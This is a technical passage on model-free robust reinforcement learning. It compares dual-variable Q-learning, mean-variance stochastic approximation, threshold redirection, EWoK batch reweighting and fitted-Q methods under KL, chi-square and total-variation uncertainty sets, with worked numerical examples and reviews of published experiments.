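Another way to avoid the bias is to choose the dual variable before seeing the draw. For the penalised form with a fixed λ, the only dual variable is η. If η comes from earlier draws, a new draw s' gives an unbiased estimate of the dual value at that η. Yang and colleagues use this in a form of Q-learning that stores η and improves it by gradient steps. With the chi-square penalty, and with η shifted by 2λ as in the earlier table of penalised worst cases, the two updates at a state-action pair are

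η ← η + α·( 1 − max(η − V(s'), 0)/(2λ) )

Q ← (1−β)·Q + β·( r + γ·[ η − λ − max(η − V(s'), 0)²/(4λ) ] ).

The first update moves η along the slope of the dual and keeps it inside a bounded interval. The second uses the dual value as the target.

In the running example with λ = 4.91, the best η is 17.22. The bracket in the second update is 9.66, 5.90 or −2.79, depending on the state drawn. Averaged over draws, it equals 6.91, the correct penalised worst case. Any other η makes the target too low on average, because the best η maximises the bracket's average. The shortfall grows with the square of the error in η, so it is small when η is nearly right. It is 0.05 if η is off by 1 and 0.46 if η is off by 3.

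The best η changes whenever the value table does, so the learner has to keep adjusting η. Yang and colleagues do this in two ways.

With a simulator, the learner restarts η from a fixed value before every Q-update, takes T' gradient steps with one draw each, then uses one more draw for the update itself. The guaranteed error of the inner search falls only like 1/√T', so an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² draws per update. The number of updates also grows like 1/ε². The total for the chi-square penalty is of order

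SA/((1−γ)⁷ε⁴) · max{ 1/(λ²(1−γ)⁴), λ² },

which means that halving the error takes 16 times as many draws. Yang and colleagues note that starting each search from the previous η would save steps in practice, but they could not prove it because the value table changes in between.

On a single trajectory, the learner keeps the previous η and updates Q and η once per step, only at the visited pair. The step size for η shrinks like t^(−2/3) and the one for Q like 1/t, so η adapts faster than the Q-values it tracks. The error falls like t^(−1/3), so the number of steps needed to reach error ε grows like 1/ε³. The proof requires the trajectory to visit every pair and mix quickly, and the dual to curve downwards at its maximum so that gradient steps pull η back firmly. Yang and colleagues verify this curvature for chi-square, and say that the same requirement would reduce the simulator version's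 total from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³.

The constants are very large. Jiao and Li write the chi-square bound for a single trajectory as

1/(μ_min⁹(1−γ)⁹ε³) · ( 1/(1−γ)⁶ + t_mix³ ).

Even if a trajectory visits 20 state-action pairs equally often, the factor 1/μ_min⁹ alone is about 500 billion.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on the 10-state chain from their earlier experiment, with γ = 0.9. In each of the first nine states, one action keeps the process in place with probability p and otherwise moves it to the next state, and the other action reverses the two probabilities. The reward is 1 per step until the process reaches the last state, where the reward is 0.

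For the simulator version, they ran 1,000 Q-updates per pair with 10, 50 or 100 gradient steps before each update, and repeated every setting with 100 random seeds. More gradient steps gave a smaller final error. The error also fell as λ increased, whereas it had risen in their model-based experiment on the same chain. They attribute the reversal mainly to the inner search, since a small λ magnifies errors in η.

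The trajectory version ran for 4 million steps, with the last state leading back to the first so that every state-action pair kept recurring. The method learned poorly at λ = 0.5 but converged for large λ. Its error was larger when the behaviour policy rarely chose one of the actions. After a million draws, the trajectory version was more accurate than the simulator version, although the proofs for a simulator need fewer assumptions. Keeping η from one update to the next may explain part of the difference in accuracy, but the two experiments also used slightly different chains.

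### Tracking the mean and the mean square

The variance penalty for small KL sets replaces the worst case with E0[V] − √(2δ·Var0(V)), so it has no dual variable to learn. But the sample variance of a single draw is zero, so the plug-in estimate is again V(s'). Wang and Zhang's algorithm, mean-variance stochastic approximation, estimates the variance from running averages instead. For each state-action pair, it stores a Q-value U, an average m of the next-state value and an average g of that value's square. Each round has three steps.

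1. Compute the standard deviation from the stored averages, sd = √(g − m² + c), where c is zero or a tiny constant such as 0.000001.
2. Compute the new Q-value U + α_n·( r + γm − γ√(2δ)·sd − U ).
3. Draw one next state s', find V(s') from the old Q-values, and update the averages:

   m ← m + β_n·( V(s') − m )

   g ← g + β_n·( V(s')² − g ).

The mean and the mean square are both linear in P0, so a single draw gives an unbiased estimate of each. The square root is applied only to averages of many draws, so the bias it introduces shrinks as the averages converge.

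The averages have to follow a changing value table, so they need larger steps than the Q-values. Wang and Zhang set the step size to α_n = a/(n+a) for the Q-values and β_n = b/(n+a)^τ for the averages, with τ between 1/2 and 1. With a = 7, b = 1 and τ = 0.7, α_n is 0.0007 and β_n is 0.0016 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds they are 0.000007 and 0.00006, so the averages adapt about nine times as fast as the Q-values.

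Wang and Zhang prove that the Q-values converge with probability 1 if γ(1+√(2δ)) is below 1, the contraction condition from the section on value penalties. If each state also has a single best action, and either c is positive or every pair has some variance in its next-state value, then √n times the error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. They give a formula for the distribution's covariance. The error therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2), as in ordinary Q-learning. The two averages converge more slowly, like n^(−τ/2), but the small steps for U smooth out their noise.

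The method converges to the solution for the variance penalty with the constant c included, not to the exact KL solution. Including c changes the solution by at most γ√(2δc)/(1 − γ(1+√(2δ))), or about 0.003 at γ = 0.7, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.000001.

Wang and Zhang tested the algorithm on the inventory problem they had used for the variance penalty, with γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1. Each unit sold for 3 and cost 2 to order. Each unit in stock cost 0.2, and each unit of backlog cost 3. On logarithmic axes, the error fell with a slope of −0.49, close to the predicted −0.5. They measured this error against the solution for the variance penalty, so it excludes the penalty's own approximation error.

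They also ran the algorithm 1,000 times for 20,000 rounds each and compared the errors at two state-action pairs with the predicted normal distribution. The predicted 95 per cent region contained 92.8 per cent of the runs. With 1,000 runs, chance would typically move this figure by about 0.7 percentage points, so the errors were probably spread slightly more widely than predicted. The parameters were also just outside the theorem's range, with γ(1+√(2δ)) at 1.013. To get confidence intervals for learned Q-values, a user would have to estimate the covariance during the run, which Wang and Zhang leave for future work.

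### Comparing the methods

The table gives the order of each quantity. An update here means a change to one Q-value.

| Method | Draws per update | Numbers stored | Total draws as ε shrinks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Q-learning | 1 | SA | 1/ε² | Contamination set |
| Large batches with variance reduction | 1/ε | A few times SA | 1/ε² | KL with δ at most of order p_min, generative model |
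| Multilevel Monte Carlo, no cap | 5 on average at g = 5/8 | SA | 1/ε² | KL with δ up to about p_min/2, generative model |
| Dual gradient steps, simulator | 1/ε² | SA | 1/ε⁴ | Penalised form, generative model |
| Dual gradient steps, one trajectory | 1 | 2SA | 1/ε³ | Penalised form, fast mixing, curved dual |
| Mean-variance stochastic approximation | 1 | 3SA | 1/ε², in the limit of many rounds | Small KL radius, unique best actions, generative model |

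Comparing only the powers of ε misses large differences in the other factors. For KL sets, Wang, Bastian and colleagues find that model-free methods generally need more draws than model-based ones. The variance-reduced bound is larger than even the older model-based bound, SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²), by a factor of 1/p_min², which is 10,000 at p_min = 0.01. They also list a model-free bound with only one factor of 1/p_min, but it has (1−γ)⁵ instead of (1−γ)⁴. Mean-variance stochastic approximation has no comparable bound, because a limit theorem doesn't establish how many rounds are enough.

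The main advantage of all these methods is that they use less memory. With 100,000 states and 10 actions, storing three numbers per state-action pair takes 24 megabytes, while a full table of observed frequencies takes 800 gigabytes. If the observed frequencies fit in memory, storing them is usually better, because a model-free learner has to start sampling again whenever the user changes the radius or the uncertainty set.

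When the model is too large to store in memory, the choice of method depends largely on the uncertainty set and on whether samples come from a generative model or a single trajectory. For a small KL radius and a generative model, mean-variance stochastic approximation is the simplest choice, and the same update suits a chi-square set with ρ = 2δ wherever the two operators agree. Capped multilevel Monte Carlo handles larger radii. On a single trajectory, the dual gradient method works for the chi-square penalty, but slowly. For total variation, Jiao and Li's resampling method needs one draw per update, works on a single trajectory, and uses a total number of samples that grows like 1/ε².

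## Redirecting or reweighting nominal next states to imitate the worst case

The methods described so far keep the simulator's next states and correct the update with a penalty or a dual variable. A learner can instead alter the next states so that they follow the worst-case distribution and apply an ordinary update. This takes one nominal draw and an occasional coin toss for total variation, but a batch of draws from the same state-action pair for KL.

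### Redirecting single draws under total variation

A total variation adversary moves probability σ from the highest-value next states to the lowest-value state. Jiao and Li imitate this one draw at a time. Each state-action pair has a threshold τ, the value at which the adversary's budget runs out. Next states worth more than τ have a total nominal probability below σ, and those worth τ or more have at least σ. When the simulator draws s', the learner

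- keeps s' if V(s') is below τ
- replaces s' with the lowest-value state if V(s') is above τ
- replaces s' with probability (σ − Pr(V > τ)) / Pr(V = τ) if V(s') equals τ.

In the running example (values 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), the threshold is 10 when σ = 0.1. The learner redirects each draw of the best state with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The next states then have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their mean value is 6.4, the true worst case. When σ = 0.6, the threshold is 6, so the learner redirects every draw of the best state and a quarter of the draws of the middle one. The mean value is then 1.8, which is also the true worst case.

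The altered state is used only in the target of the Q-learning update. The process continues from the state the simulator produced, so the method works on a single trajectory.

The coin toss adds noise. In the example with σ = 0.1, the value of the altered state has a variance of 13.4. If the learner instead used the average over the coin toss, 0.8·10 + 0.2·0 = 8, whenever the simulator draws the best state, the mean would still be 6.4 but the variance would fall to 5.4.

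### Finding the threshold by bisection

The threshold depends on P0, so the learner has to estimate it, and a tiny error can change the mean a lot. In the example, the learner would redirect every draw of the best state with a threshold of 9.99, giving a mean of 2.4, but would redirect nothing with a threshold of 10.01, giving a mean of 7.4. Jiao and Li therefore estimate an interval around the threshold, along with the probability that the next state's value lies above each end.

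1. Start with an interval from −0.1 to 1/(1−γ), which contains every possible value.
2. Over the next N draws at the pair, record the share of next states worth more than the midpoint.
3. If this share is at least σ, make the midpoint the new lower end. Otherwise make it the new upper end.
4. Repeat until the interval is shorter than a chosen tolerance.

The learner keeps a draw if its value is at or below the lower end and redirects it if its value is above the upper end. In between, it redirects the draw with probability (σ − p_R)/(p_L − p_R), where p_L and p_R are the recorded shares above the lower and upper ends. With exact shares, the example at γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1 proceeds as follows.

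| Halvings | Interval | p_L | p_R | Redirection probability inside | Mean of altered values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 4.95 to 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 7.475 to 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 6.40 |

Before any halving, the learner redirects every draw with probability σ, which is the contamination update. Each halving concentrates the redirection on better states. Two halvings are enough here because the three values are far apart. In general, the values inside the final interval differ by at most its length, so treating them alike changes the mean by at most that length. Reaching a length of 0.005 takes 11 halvings.

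The recorded shares are also uncertain. If 507 of 1,000 draws land in the best state, the redirection probability is 0.197 instead of 0.2 and the mean is 6.41. Jiao and Li prove that this error is at most of order √(max{1−γ, σ}/N) times the range of the value function, plus the tolerance.

### Stages with delayed value tables

A threshold is correct for only one value table, but Q-learning changes the table at every step. Jiao and Li therefore divide the run into stages. During stage k, the learner computes targets from the value table at the end of stage k−2, using thresholds it estimated during stage k−1. It also uses the same draws to estimate thresholds for the table from the end of stage k−1. This way, the learner never applies a threshold to the draws it was estimated from, and no draws are used only to estimate thresholds.

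Because of the delay, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of γ every two stages, so the method needs about twice as many stages as value iteration needs sweeps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's formula gives 175 stages if its unspecified constant is 100, the value Jiao and Li use in their simulations.

Their schedule assigns more than a third of all draws to the first stage. The value table is still zero then, so the targets contain only the rewards, which the learner already knows. A user could set Q(s,a) = r(s,a) and skip this stage. A harder practical problem is that, when the samples come from a trajectory, the user has to supply μ_min, the long-run share of steps at the least visited state-action pair, before the run, because the step sizes and the number of draws per halving depend on it.

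### Memory and rates

The learner stores about a dozen numbers for each state-action pair: a Q-value, the finished thresholds and redirection probability, and the unfinished bisection. It also keeps a few value tables. With 100,000 states and 10 actions, the total is roughly 100 megabytes.

On a single trajectory, the number of steps that suffices for an error of ε in every Q-value is, up to logarithms,

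1/(μ_min(1−γ)³·max{1−γ, σ}·ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ)),

where t_mix is the mixing time. With a generative model, the total number of draws is

SA/((1−γ)³·max{1−γ, σ}·ε²).

Both bounds are at least as good as the corresponding ones for ordinary Q-learning, and better by a factor of σ/(1−γ) when σ exceeds 1−γ and ε is small. The simulator rate is still 1/(1−γ) times the minimax rate, which value iteration on an estimated model attains. In the earlier problem with 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the simulator rate gives 1 billion draws and the minimax rate gives 10 million. The theorem multiplies the simulator rate by six logarithmic factors, whose product exceeds 10 million in that problem, so the rate shows how the number of draws scales but not how many are needed.

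Plain Q-learning provably has the extra factor in ordinary MDPs, and Jiao and Li conjecture that it is also unavoidable in the robust version. Variance reduction removes the factor in ordinary MDPs, but whether it would do so in the robust case is an open question.

Jiao and Li checked the scaling on an MDP with two states, one giving a reward of 1 per step until the process moves to the other, which gives none. They searched for the smallest number of draws at which at least 48 of 50 runs had an error of no more than 0.5. As the effective horizon rose from 5 to 30, this number grew roughly as the fourth power of the horizon at σ = 0.001 and the third power at σ = 0.2, as the theorem predicts. At γ = 0.95, the number also fell as σ increased, about as predicted. The two actions in each state are identical, so the simulations test the estimated values but not the choice of policy.

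### Choosing from a batch under KL

A KL adversary raises the probabilities of several next states at once, each in proportion to its nominal probability, so sending draws to a single worst state would give the wrong distribution. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, choose among several nominal draws instead. Their method, EWoK, starts from the relation

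P_worst(s') = P0(s')·exp(−(V(s') − ω)/λ),

where V is the robust value function of the current policy. This is the exponential tilt from the KL dual, with the normalising constant written as a threshold ω. States worth less than ω become more likely and states worth more become less likely. The threshold is the KL-penalised worst case computed earlier, which is 6.91 in the running example at λ = 10.81.

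At every step of training, EWoK does the following.

1. Choose an action a in the current state s with the current policy.
2. Draw N next states from the simulator at (s,a).
3. Select one of them with probability proportional to exp(−V(s')/λ).
4. Store the transition to the selected state, continue from there, and train the policy and the value function with any non-robust algorithm.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues subtract the batch average, their estimate of ω, from V(s'). This does not affect the selection, because subtracting a constant multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

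They also prove that an iterative procedure converges for a fixed policy. It starts with the nominal kernel, computes the policy's exact value, tilts the kernel by that value, and repeats. Each round multiplies the distance to the robust value by at most γ. The theorem assumes exact values and a λ that matches the radius at every state-action pair, but the practical algorithm has neither.

### What the approximations change

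A small batch makes the adversary too weak, for the same reason that a plug-in estimate is too high. The table gives the average value of the selected state in the running example with λ = 10.81.

| Draws in the batch | Average value of the selected state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 6.97 |
| 5 | 6.63 |
| 10 | 6.50 |
| 15 | 6.46 |
| Unlimited | 6.37 |

For a given λ, rejection sampling would remove this bias. The learner would draw next states until it accepts one, accepting each with probability exp(−(V(s') − V_min)/λ). Accepted states follow the tilted distribution exactly, and in the example acceptance takes 1.9 draws on average. But the number of draws varies between steps, and the learner needs a lower bound on the value function.

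EWoK also uses the same λ everywhere. As with a divergence penalty, this corresponds to a different radius at each state-action pair. But EWoK doesn't add the penalty for the adversary's departures from the nominal model to the value, so with a fixed λ, raising the value of a next state can lower the value computed for the action. Suppose an action leads with equal odds to a state worth x or a state worth 0, and λ = 1. The mean under the tilt is 0.27 for x = 1 but only 0.14 for x = 3, because the weight on the good state shrinks faster than its value grows. This can't happen with a hard KL limit, since raising a state's value never lowers the minimum expected value over a fixed set of distributions.

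### When no sampled next state is bad

EWoK can select only from the states in the batch. In the running example, the state worth 0 is missing from a batch of 10 with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and the selected state is then worth at least 6, however small λ is. In general, the probability of selecting a state can't exceed the probability that it appears in the batch, which is at most N times its nominal probability. The adversary can therefore do no more harm than it would by putting all the probability on the worst 1/N of outcomes.

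This matters when disasters are rare. In the earlier example, a KL adversary with δ = 0.05 raises the probability of a disaster from 0.001 to 0.023. EWoK with the matching λ of about 3.2 and a batch of 10 raises it to only 0.007. With this batch size, lowering λ further can't raise the probability above 0.01.

Jiao and Li's redirection avoids this problem because it takes the lowest-value state from the value table, so that state needn't appear among the draws at that pair. It works even when the simulator is deterministic, a case in which both EWoK and exact KL value iteration reduce to the non-robust algorithm.

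One way to obtain bad next states is to vary the simulator. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) draw next states from an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters and give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly. They consider it infeasible to sample directly from the tilted distribution in deterministic simulators, so they put the sampled values into the KL dual instead of selecting a state. A neural network predicts a separate λ for each state, and a bisection adjusts it to the KL limit. They also warn against taking the worst of m sampled values, which corresponds to a KL radius of log m around the observed frequencies, or 2.3 for ten draws.

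In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) train a network to generate whole trajectories and steer it towards those with low returns. The learner then doesn't have to wait for the simulator to produce a bad outcome, but it depends on the network to model accurately what can happen.

### Experiments with EWoK

Wang, Gadot and colleagues first tested the method on a grid in which the shortest path to the goal runs beside a cliff. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.04. The optimal policy for the nominal kernel follows the edge, while the robust policy for a KL radius of 0.4 keeps away from it. Q-learning with EWoK, using batches of 5 and λ = 0.4, learned a policy close to the robust one, although its adversary was weaker than the KL set allows. Within that set, the probability of a slip towards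 the cliff can rise from 0.04 to about 0.31, but only 18 per cent of batches contain such a slip.

The larger experiments combined EWoK with four standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and making a simulated two-legged walker stand, walk or run. The walker's state has 24 numbers and its action has 6.

| Task | Algorithm | Random seeds | Batch size | λ | Training time without and with EWoK |
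|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Double DQN | 40 | 15 | 0.1 | 4 and 5 minutes |
| Cartpole | PPO | 20 | 15 | 0.2 | 60 and 60 minutes |
| Walker, three tasks | SAC | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 and 6 hours |
| Walker, three tasks | TD3 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 6 and 7 hours |

They trained each policy under fixed conditions with some random noise, then tested it under changed conditions, averaging results over 30 episodes for each condition. On Cartpole, they raised the standard deviation of the noise in the cart's position from 0.01 to up to 0.1, and varied gravity from 0.1 to 30 and the pole length from half to ten times its training value. On the walker tasks, they shifted the mean of the action noise by up to 0.3 in either direction and changed the joint damping and the lengths of the thigh and torso.

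The paper reports returns only as plots. On Cartpole, policies trained with EWoK did better under changed conditions than policies trained with the same algorithms alone. They also did better than domain randomisation, even though it trains on varied values of the parameter being tested. On the walker tasks, EWoK generally lost less performance than the plain algorithms as conditions changed, but on the running task its returns were lower under the training conditions. Smaller values of λ made the walker policies more robust. Very small batches limited the gain over the plain algorithms, but larger batches didn't always increase it.

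In these comparisons, EWoK and the plain algorithms trained for the same number of steps, but EWoK used more simulator draws. A million-step walker run used about ten million draws with EWoK, and nobody knows how the plain algorithms would have done with ten times the data. The tests also go beyond the theory, because reweighting the simulator's noise can't turn a short pole into a long one. Wang, Gadot and colleagues chose such changes to test whether the method helps outside its assumptions, so the results are evidence of general robustness but don't confirm the KL guarantee.

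No one appears to have independently repeated these experiments. Two works from the same year compared robust methods on simulated robots but didn't include EWoK. Like EWoK, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, but it trains a sequence of non-robust policies against bad models that it finds by search. The benchmark suite *RRLS* (2024) tested five other methods and found that domain randomisation beat the robust ones on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. EWoK's lead over domain randomisation on Cartpole may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

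### Access to the simulator

Redirection needs one draw per update and no control over the simulator, whereas EWoK needs N draws from the same state and action and must continue from the one it selects. An implementation of EWoK must therefore save the simulator's state, restore it N times and load the selected result. If the only randomness is noise added after a deterministic step, as on Cartpole, the implementation can run that step once and redraw only the noise.

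Jiang (2025) points out in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* that users often take the ability to restore a state for granted, although a complex simulator may have hidden variables that the observed state doesn't determine. Restoring an observed state then requires sampling those variables from their distribution given the history, which is often infeasible to do exactly.

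### Errors in the value estimate

Both methods use the current value estimate to decide which next states are bad. Suppose the estimate is off by at most d in every state. Redirection uses the same table to choose the altered state and to value it, so by the contraction argument this error changes the expected target by at most γd. If a learner instead uses the estimate to pick the worst distribution and then trains a policy under it, the true mean next value is at most 2d above the true worst case. It is never below the worst case, because the chosen distribution is still in the uncertainty set, so mistakes about which states are bad make the adversary too weak.

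In EWoK such mistakes can persist. If the network overrates a dangerous state, the selection step avoids that state, and the learner gathers less data to correct the error. Old mistakes also stay in the buffer of stored transitions. In the walker experiments, the buffer held a million entries and training lasted a million steps, so transitions that a barely trained network had selected remained in use until the end.

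With redirection, the main danger early in a run is that value estimates are too low. The Q-table starts at zero and rewards are never negative, so an unvisited state has the lowest possible value, and redirected draws from every state-action pair go to it. If the true worst state has value 5 and σ = 0.1, this lowers the mean next value by 0.5 at every pair. The error disappears only when the learner has visited the state often enough to learn its value and the delayed tables reflect that value.

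## Extending the method to large and continuous state spaces

The simulated walker in the EWoK experiments has a state of 24 numbers. If each number could take only ten values, a value table would need 10²⁴ entries. For problems of this size, the learner replaces the table with a function, usually a weighted sum of features or a neural network, and fits the function's parameters to Bellman targets at the sampled states.

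Ordinary reinforcement learning also fits a value function, but the robust update needs more than the fitted values. The best dual variable differs between state-action pairs, so the learner also has to represent it as a function of state and action. The update uses V_min for total variation and contamination sets and the spread κ_q(V) for norm penalties, and both depend on the values of all states. Fitting can also stop the iteration from converging.

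### When fitting destroys the contraction

Each sweep of fitted value iteration computes targets and then fits the parameters to them by least squares. When the predictions are weighted sums of features, this fit is a projection. It never increases the average squared difference between two value functions, but it can increase the largest difference, which the robust Bellman operator shrinks.

A problem with two states and one weight w shows the effect. The approximate value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. From either state, the nominal kernel leads to the first state with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the adversary can move up to 0.3 of the probability mass.

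If w starts at −1, the second state is worth −2 and the adversary raises its probability to 0.4. The expected next value is −1.4, so the target is −1.26 in both states. No value of w gives both states this target. The best fit, when each state counts in proportion to how often the nominal process visits it, is w = −1.07. Each further sweep multiplies w by 1.066, so after 100 sweeps it is about −600. The values would shrink towards zero if they were stored in a table, or if w were fitted without the adversary.

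Tamar and colleagues found a condition that rules this out. Let P̂ be the kernel that generated the data. For some β below 1, every kernel P in the uncertainty set must satisfy

γ·P(s'|s,a) ≤ β·P̂(s'|s,a)

at every transition. For a fixed policy, the robust update then shrinks the average squared difference by enough that the projection can't undo it. The iteration converges, and its error is at most 1/(1−β) times the smallest error that the features allow.

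The condition is restrictive because it prevents the adversary from raising any probability by a factor of 1/γ or more. A probability of 0.100 has to stay below 0.111 at γ = 0.9, and below about 0.101 at γ = 0.99. The error bound also worsens near this limit. At γ = 0.9, allowing increases of 5 per cent gives β = 0.945 and an error factor of 18. A set that allows outcomes missing from the data violates the condition at every positive radius.

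Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive. It doesn't apply to transitions into terminal states, whose value is known to be zero. It is also unnecessary for functions that only average the targets of nearby states, such as interpolation on a grid, because averaging never increases the largest difference. But they show that the iteration can diverge if the condition fails at a single state, even when that state's value is stored exactly.

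They tested the method on an American put option, which gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price up to a deadline, so the only decision is when to sell. In their model the asset's price rises or falls by a fixed factor in each period, and the uncertainty set is a confidence interval for the probability of a rise, so the worst case is always at one end of the interval. Over 200 repetitions, the robust policy earned more than the non-robust one in bad outcomes and less in good ones, and the difference grew with the uncertainty. The method could compute the worst case at every sampled state because it had an explicit uncertainty set, so a learner with only nominal samples needs another way to find the worst case.

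### Learning the dual variable by regression

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, fit the dual variable as a second function. Their method, robust fitted Q-iteration, uses a total variation set and a fixed dataset of nominal transitions. They avoid searching for V_min by assuming a fail state, such as a fallen robot that can't get up, which earns nothing and which the process never leaves. No state can be worth less if rewards are never negative, so V_min is zero and the dual form becomes

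min E[V] = max over α of { E0[min(V, α)] − σα }.

In each round, the learner fits two functions.

1. Find the function g(s,a) that minimises the average, over the dataset, of max(g(s,a) − V(s'), 0) − (1−σ)·g(s,a).
2. Fit the new Q-function to the targets r + γ·( min(V(s'), g(s,a)) − σ·g(s,a) ).

Step 1 is quantile regression. At a single state-action pair, the minimum is at the threshold g that has a share σ of the next-state values above it. The adversary's budget runs out at this threshold, which Jiao and Li found by bisection at each pair. With continuous states, a dataset rarely contains the same pair twice, so the regression has to combine information from similar pairs.

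In the running example (values 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), g is 10 when σ = 0.1. The bracket in step 2 is then 9, 5 or −1, which averages to 6.4, the true worst case. If g is wrong but doesn't depend on the draw, the target is too low on average, because every trial value in the dual gives a lower bound.

The guarantee for K rounds and N data points is that, with high probability, the policy's loss is at most

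γ^K/(1−γ)² + √C·(√(6ε_c) + γε_d)/(1−γ)² + (16/(σ(1−γ)³))·√(18·C·L/N).

Here √C bounds how much more often any policy visits a state-action pair under the nominal kernel than the pair appears in the dataset. ε_c measures how far a robust update can fall outside the class of Q-functions, and ε_d measures how far the class of dual functions falls short of the best dual function. L is the logarithm of the number of functions in the two classes, plus a term for the confidence level.

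The bound decreases like 1/√N, as it should, but it is too loose to be informative for the experiments. With the settings used for one simulated robot (γ = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and a million data points), the last term is about 430,000 even if C = 1 and L = 10, while no policy can have a value above 100. Some of this excess comes from letting g range up to 2/(σ(1−γ)), although the best cap never exceeds 1/(1−γ).

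The program Panaganti and colleagues ran also differs from the one in the theorem. It takes gradient steps on neural networks instead of minimising each loss fully, and a generative network restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the dataset. They compared it with the same program without the robust target on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah, averaging over 20 runs.

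| Change at test time | Return without robustness | Return with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30 per cent | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50 per cent | 4,300 | 5,500 |

On Cartpole, the robust version earned 75 per cent more reward when each action had a 40 per cent chance of being disturbed. It did about as well as a method that trained on several perturbed simulators. It showed no clear gain on Hopper when actuator range or thigh stiffness changed, or on Half-Cheetah when damping or friction loss changed. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the datasets contained too little information about those parameters.

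The reason for the gains is less clear. These robot simulators are deterministic in their standard form, so each state-action pair has only one next state, and the best cap is that state's value. The exact target is therefore r + γ(1−σ)·V(s'), the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. For Hopper, with σ = 0.5, the discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.495 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to 2. A network that only roughly fits g won't reproduce this target exactly. But the non-robust program used γ = 0.99 throughout, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gains came from protection against the adversary and how much from a shorter planning horizon.

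*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) extends the two regressions to divergence penalties. The learner again fits a dual function before each update of the Q-function.

### Choosing the set so that a few draws are enough

*Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dual function by designing uncertainty sets whose worst case is easy to estimate. In its actor-critic method, a critic estimates the robust value of the current policy and an actor uses that estimate to improve the policy.

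For their double-sampling set, the learner draws m next states from the simulator at the same pair, and the adversary may change the weights on those draws within a limit δ. With two draws, the estimate of the worst case is

½·(V(s'₁) + V(s'₂)) − δ·|V(s'₁) − V(s'₂)|.

The adversary gives the worse of the two draws a weight of ½ + δ instead of ½. For a KL or total variation set, a plug-in estimate from a batch this small would be badly biased. Zhou, Liu and colleagues define the uncertainty set by the average of the weighted estimate over all possible batches, which makes the estimate unbiased by construction. After computing the target, the learner continues from a randomly chosen draw, so the states it visits still follow the nominal kernel.

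In the running example, two draws differ by 3.08 on average. With δ = 1/6, the worst case is therefore 7.4 − 0.51 = 6.89, and the probability of the worst state rises from 0.10 to 0.13. With two draws, no event can become more than 1 + 2δ times as likely, so the set protects against moderate changes in frequencies but not against rare disasters. At this δ, the probability of a disaster can rise from 0.001 to only 0.0013.

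Their other set works with a weighted sum of features, V(s) = ψ(s)·w, in which one feature is constant. It contains the distributions whose average feature vector lies within a distance δ of the nominal average, which is an example of an integral probability metric. If the average features move by at most δ, the mean value falls by at most δ‖w'‖, where w' contains all the weights except the one on the constant feature. The target for a single draw is

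r + γV(s') − γδ‖w'‖.

The learner computes this penalty from its weights, without looking at other states. Like the tabular norm penalties, the formula does not require probabilities to stay non-negative.

It also has the same weakness as a tabular penalty with equal radii. The deduction γδ‖w'‖ is the same at every state-action pair, so the weight on the constant feature absorbs it. If the process never terminates, the exact linear solution is the non-robust one minus a constant, so the deduction does not change which actions the actor should choose.

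For linear features, Zhou, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows like 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks, or 1/ε³ with the constant step size that they recommend in practice. An error from the limited features remains however many samples the learner draws. The proof for double sampling relies on the condition from Tamar and colleagues, which here becomes

δ < (1−γ)/(2γ).

At γ = 0.99, δ must be below 0.005, so a probability of 0.100 can rise only to 0.101. The experiments used δ = 1/6, more than 30 times the limit. For the feature-based set, the largest allowed δ also shrinks when some combination of features hardly varies in the data.

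According to a published proof, if the nominal kernel is linear in some features of the state-action pair, the double-sampling update keeps Q-functions linear in those features. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability x and to a state worth 0 otherwise, where x is a feature. The average gap between the values of two independently drawn next states is 20x(1−x), so the worst-case value contains an x² term and isn't linear in x. The proof incorrectly averages over the second draw as if its distribution were the same for every state-action pair.

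### Tests on simulated robots and a TurtleBot

Zhou, Liu and colleagues combined both sets with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, using neural networks with two hidden layers. The theorems for linear features don't cover this version. They trained for 3 million steps on Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah, then changed joint stiffness or actuator range and averaged over 30 runs. For double sampling, they added a little noise to the actions, because the method has no effect in a deterministic simulator, where both draws are the same.

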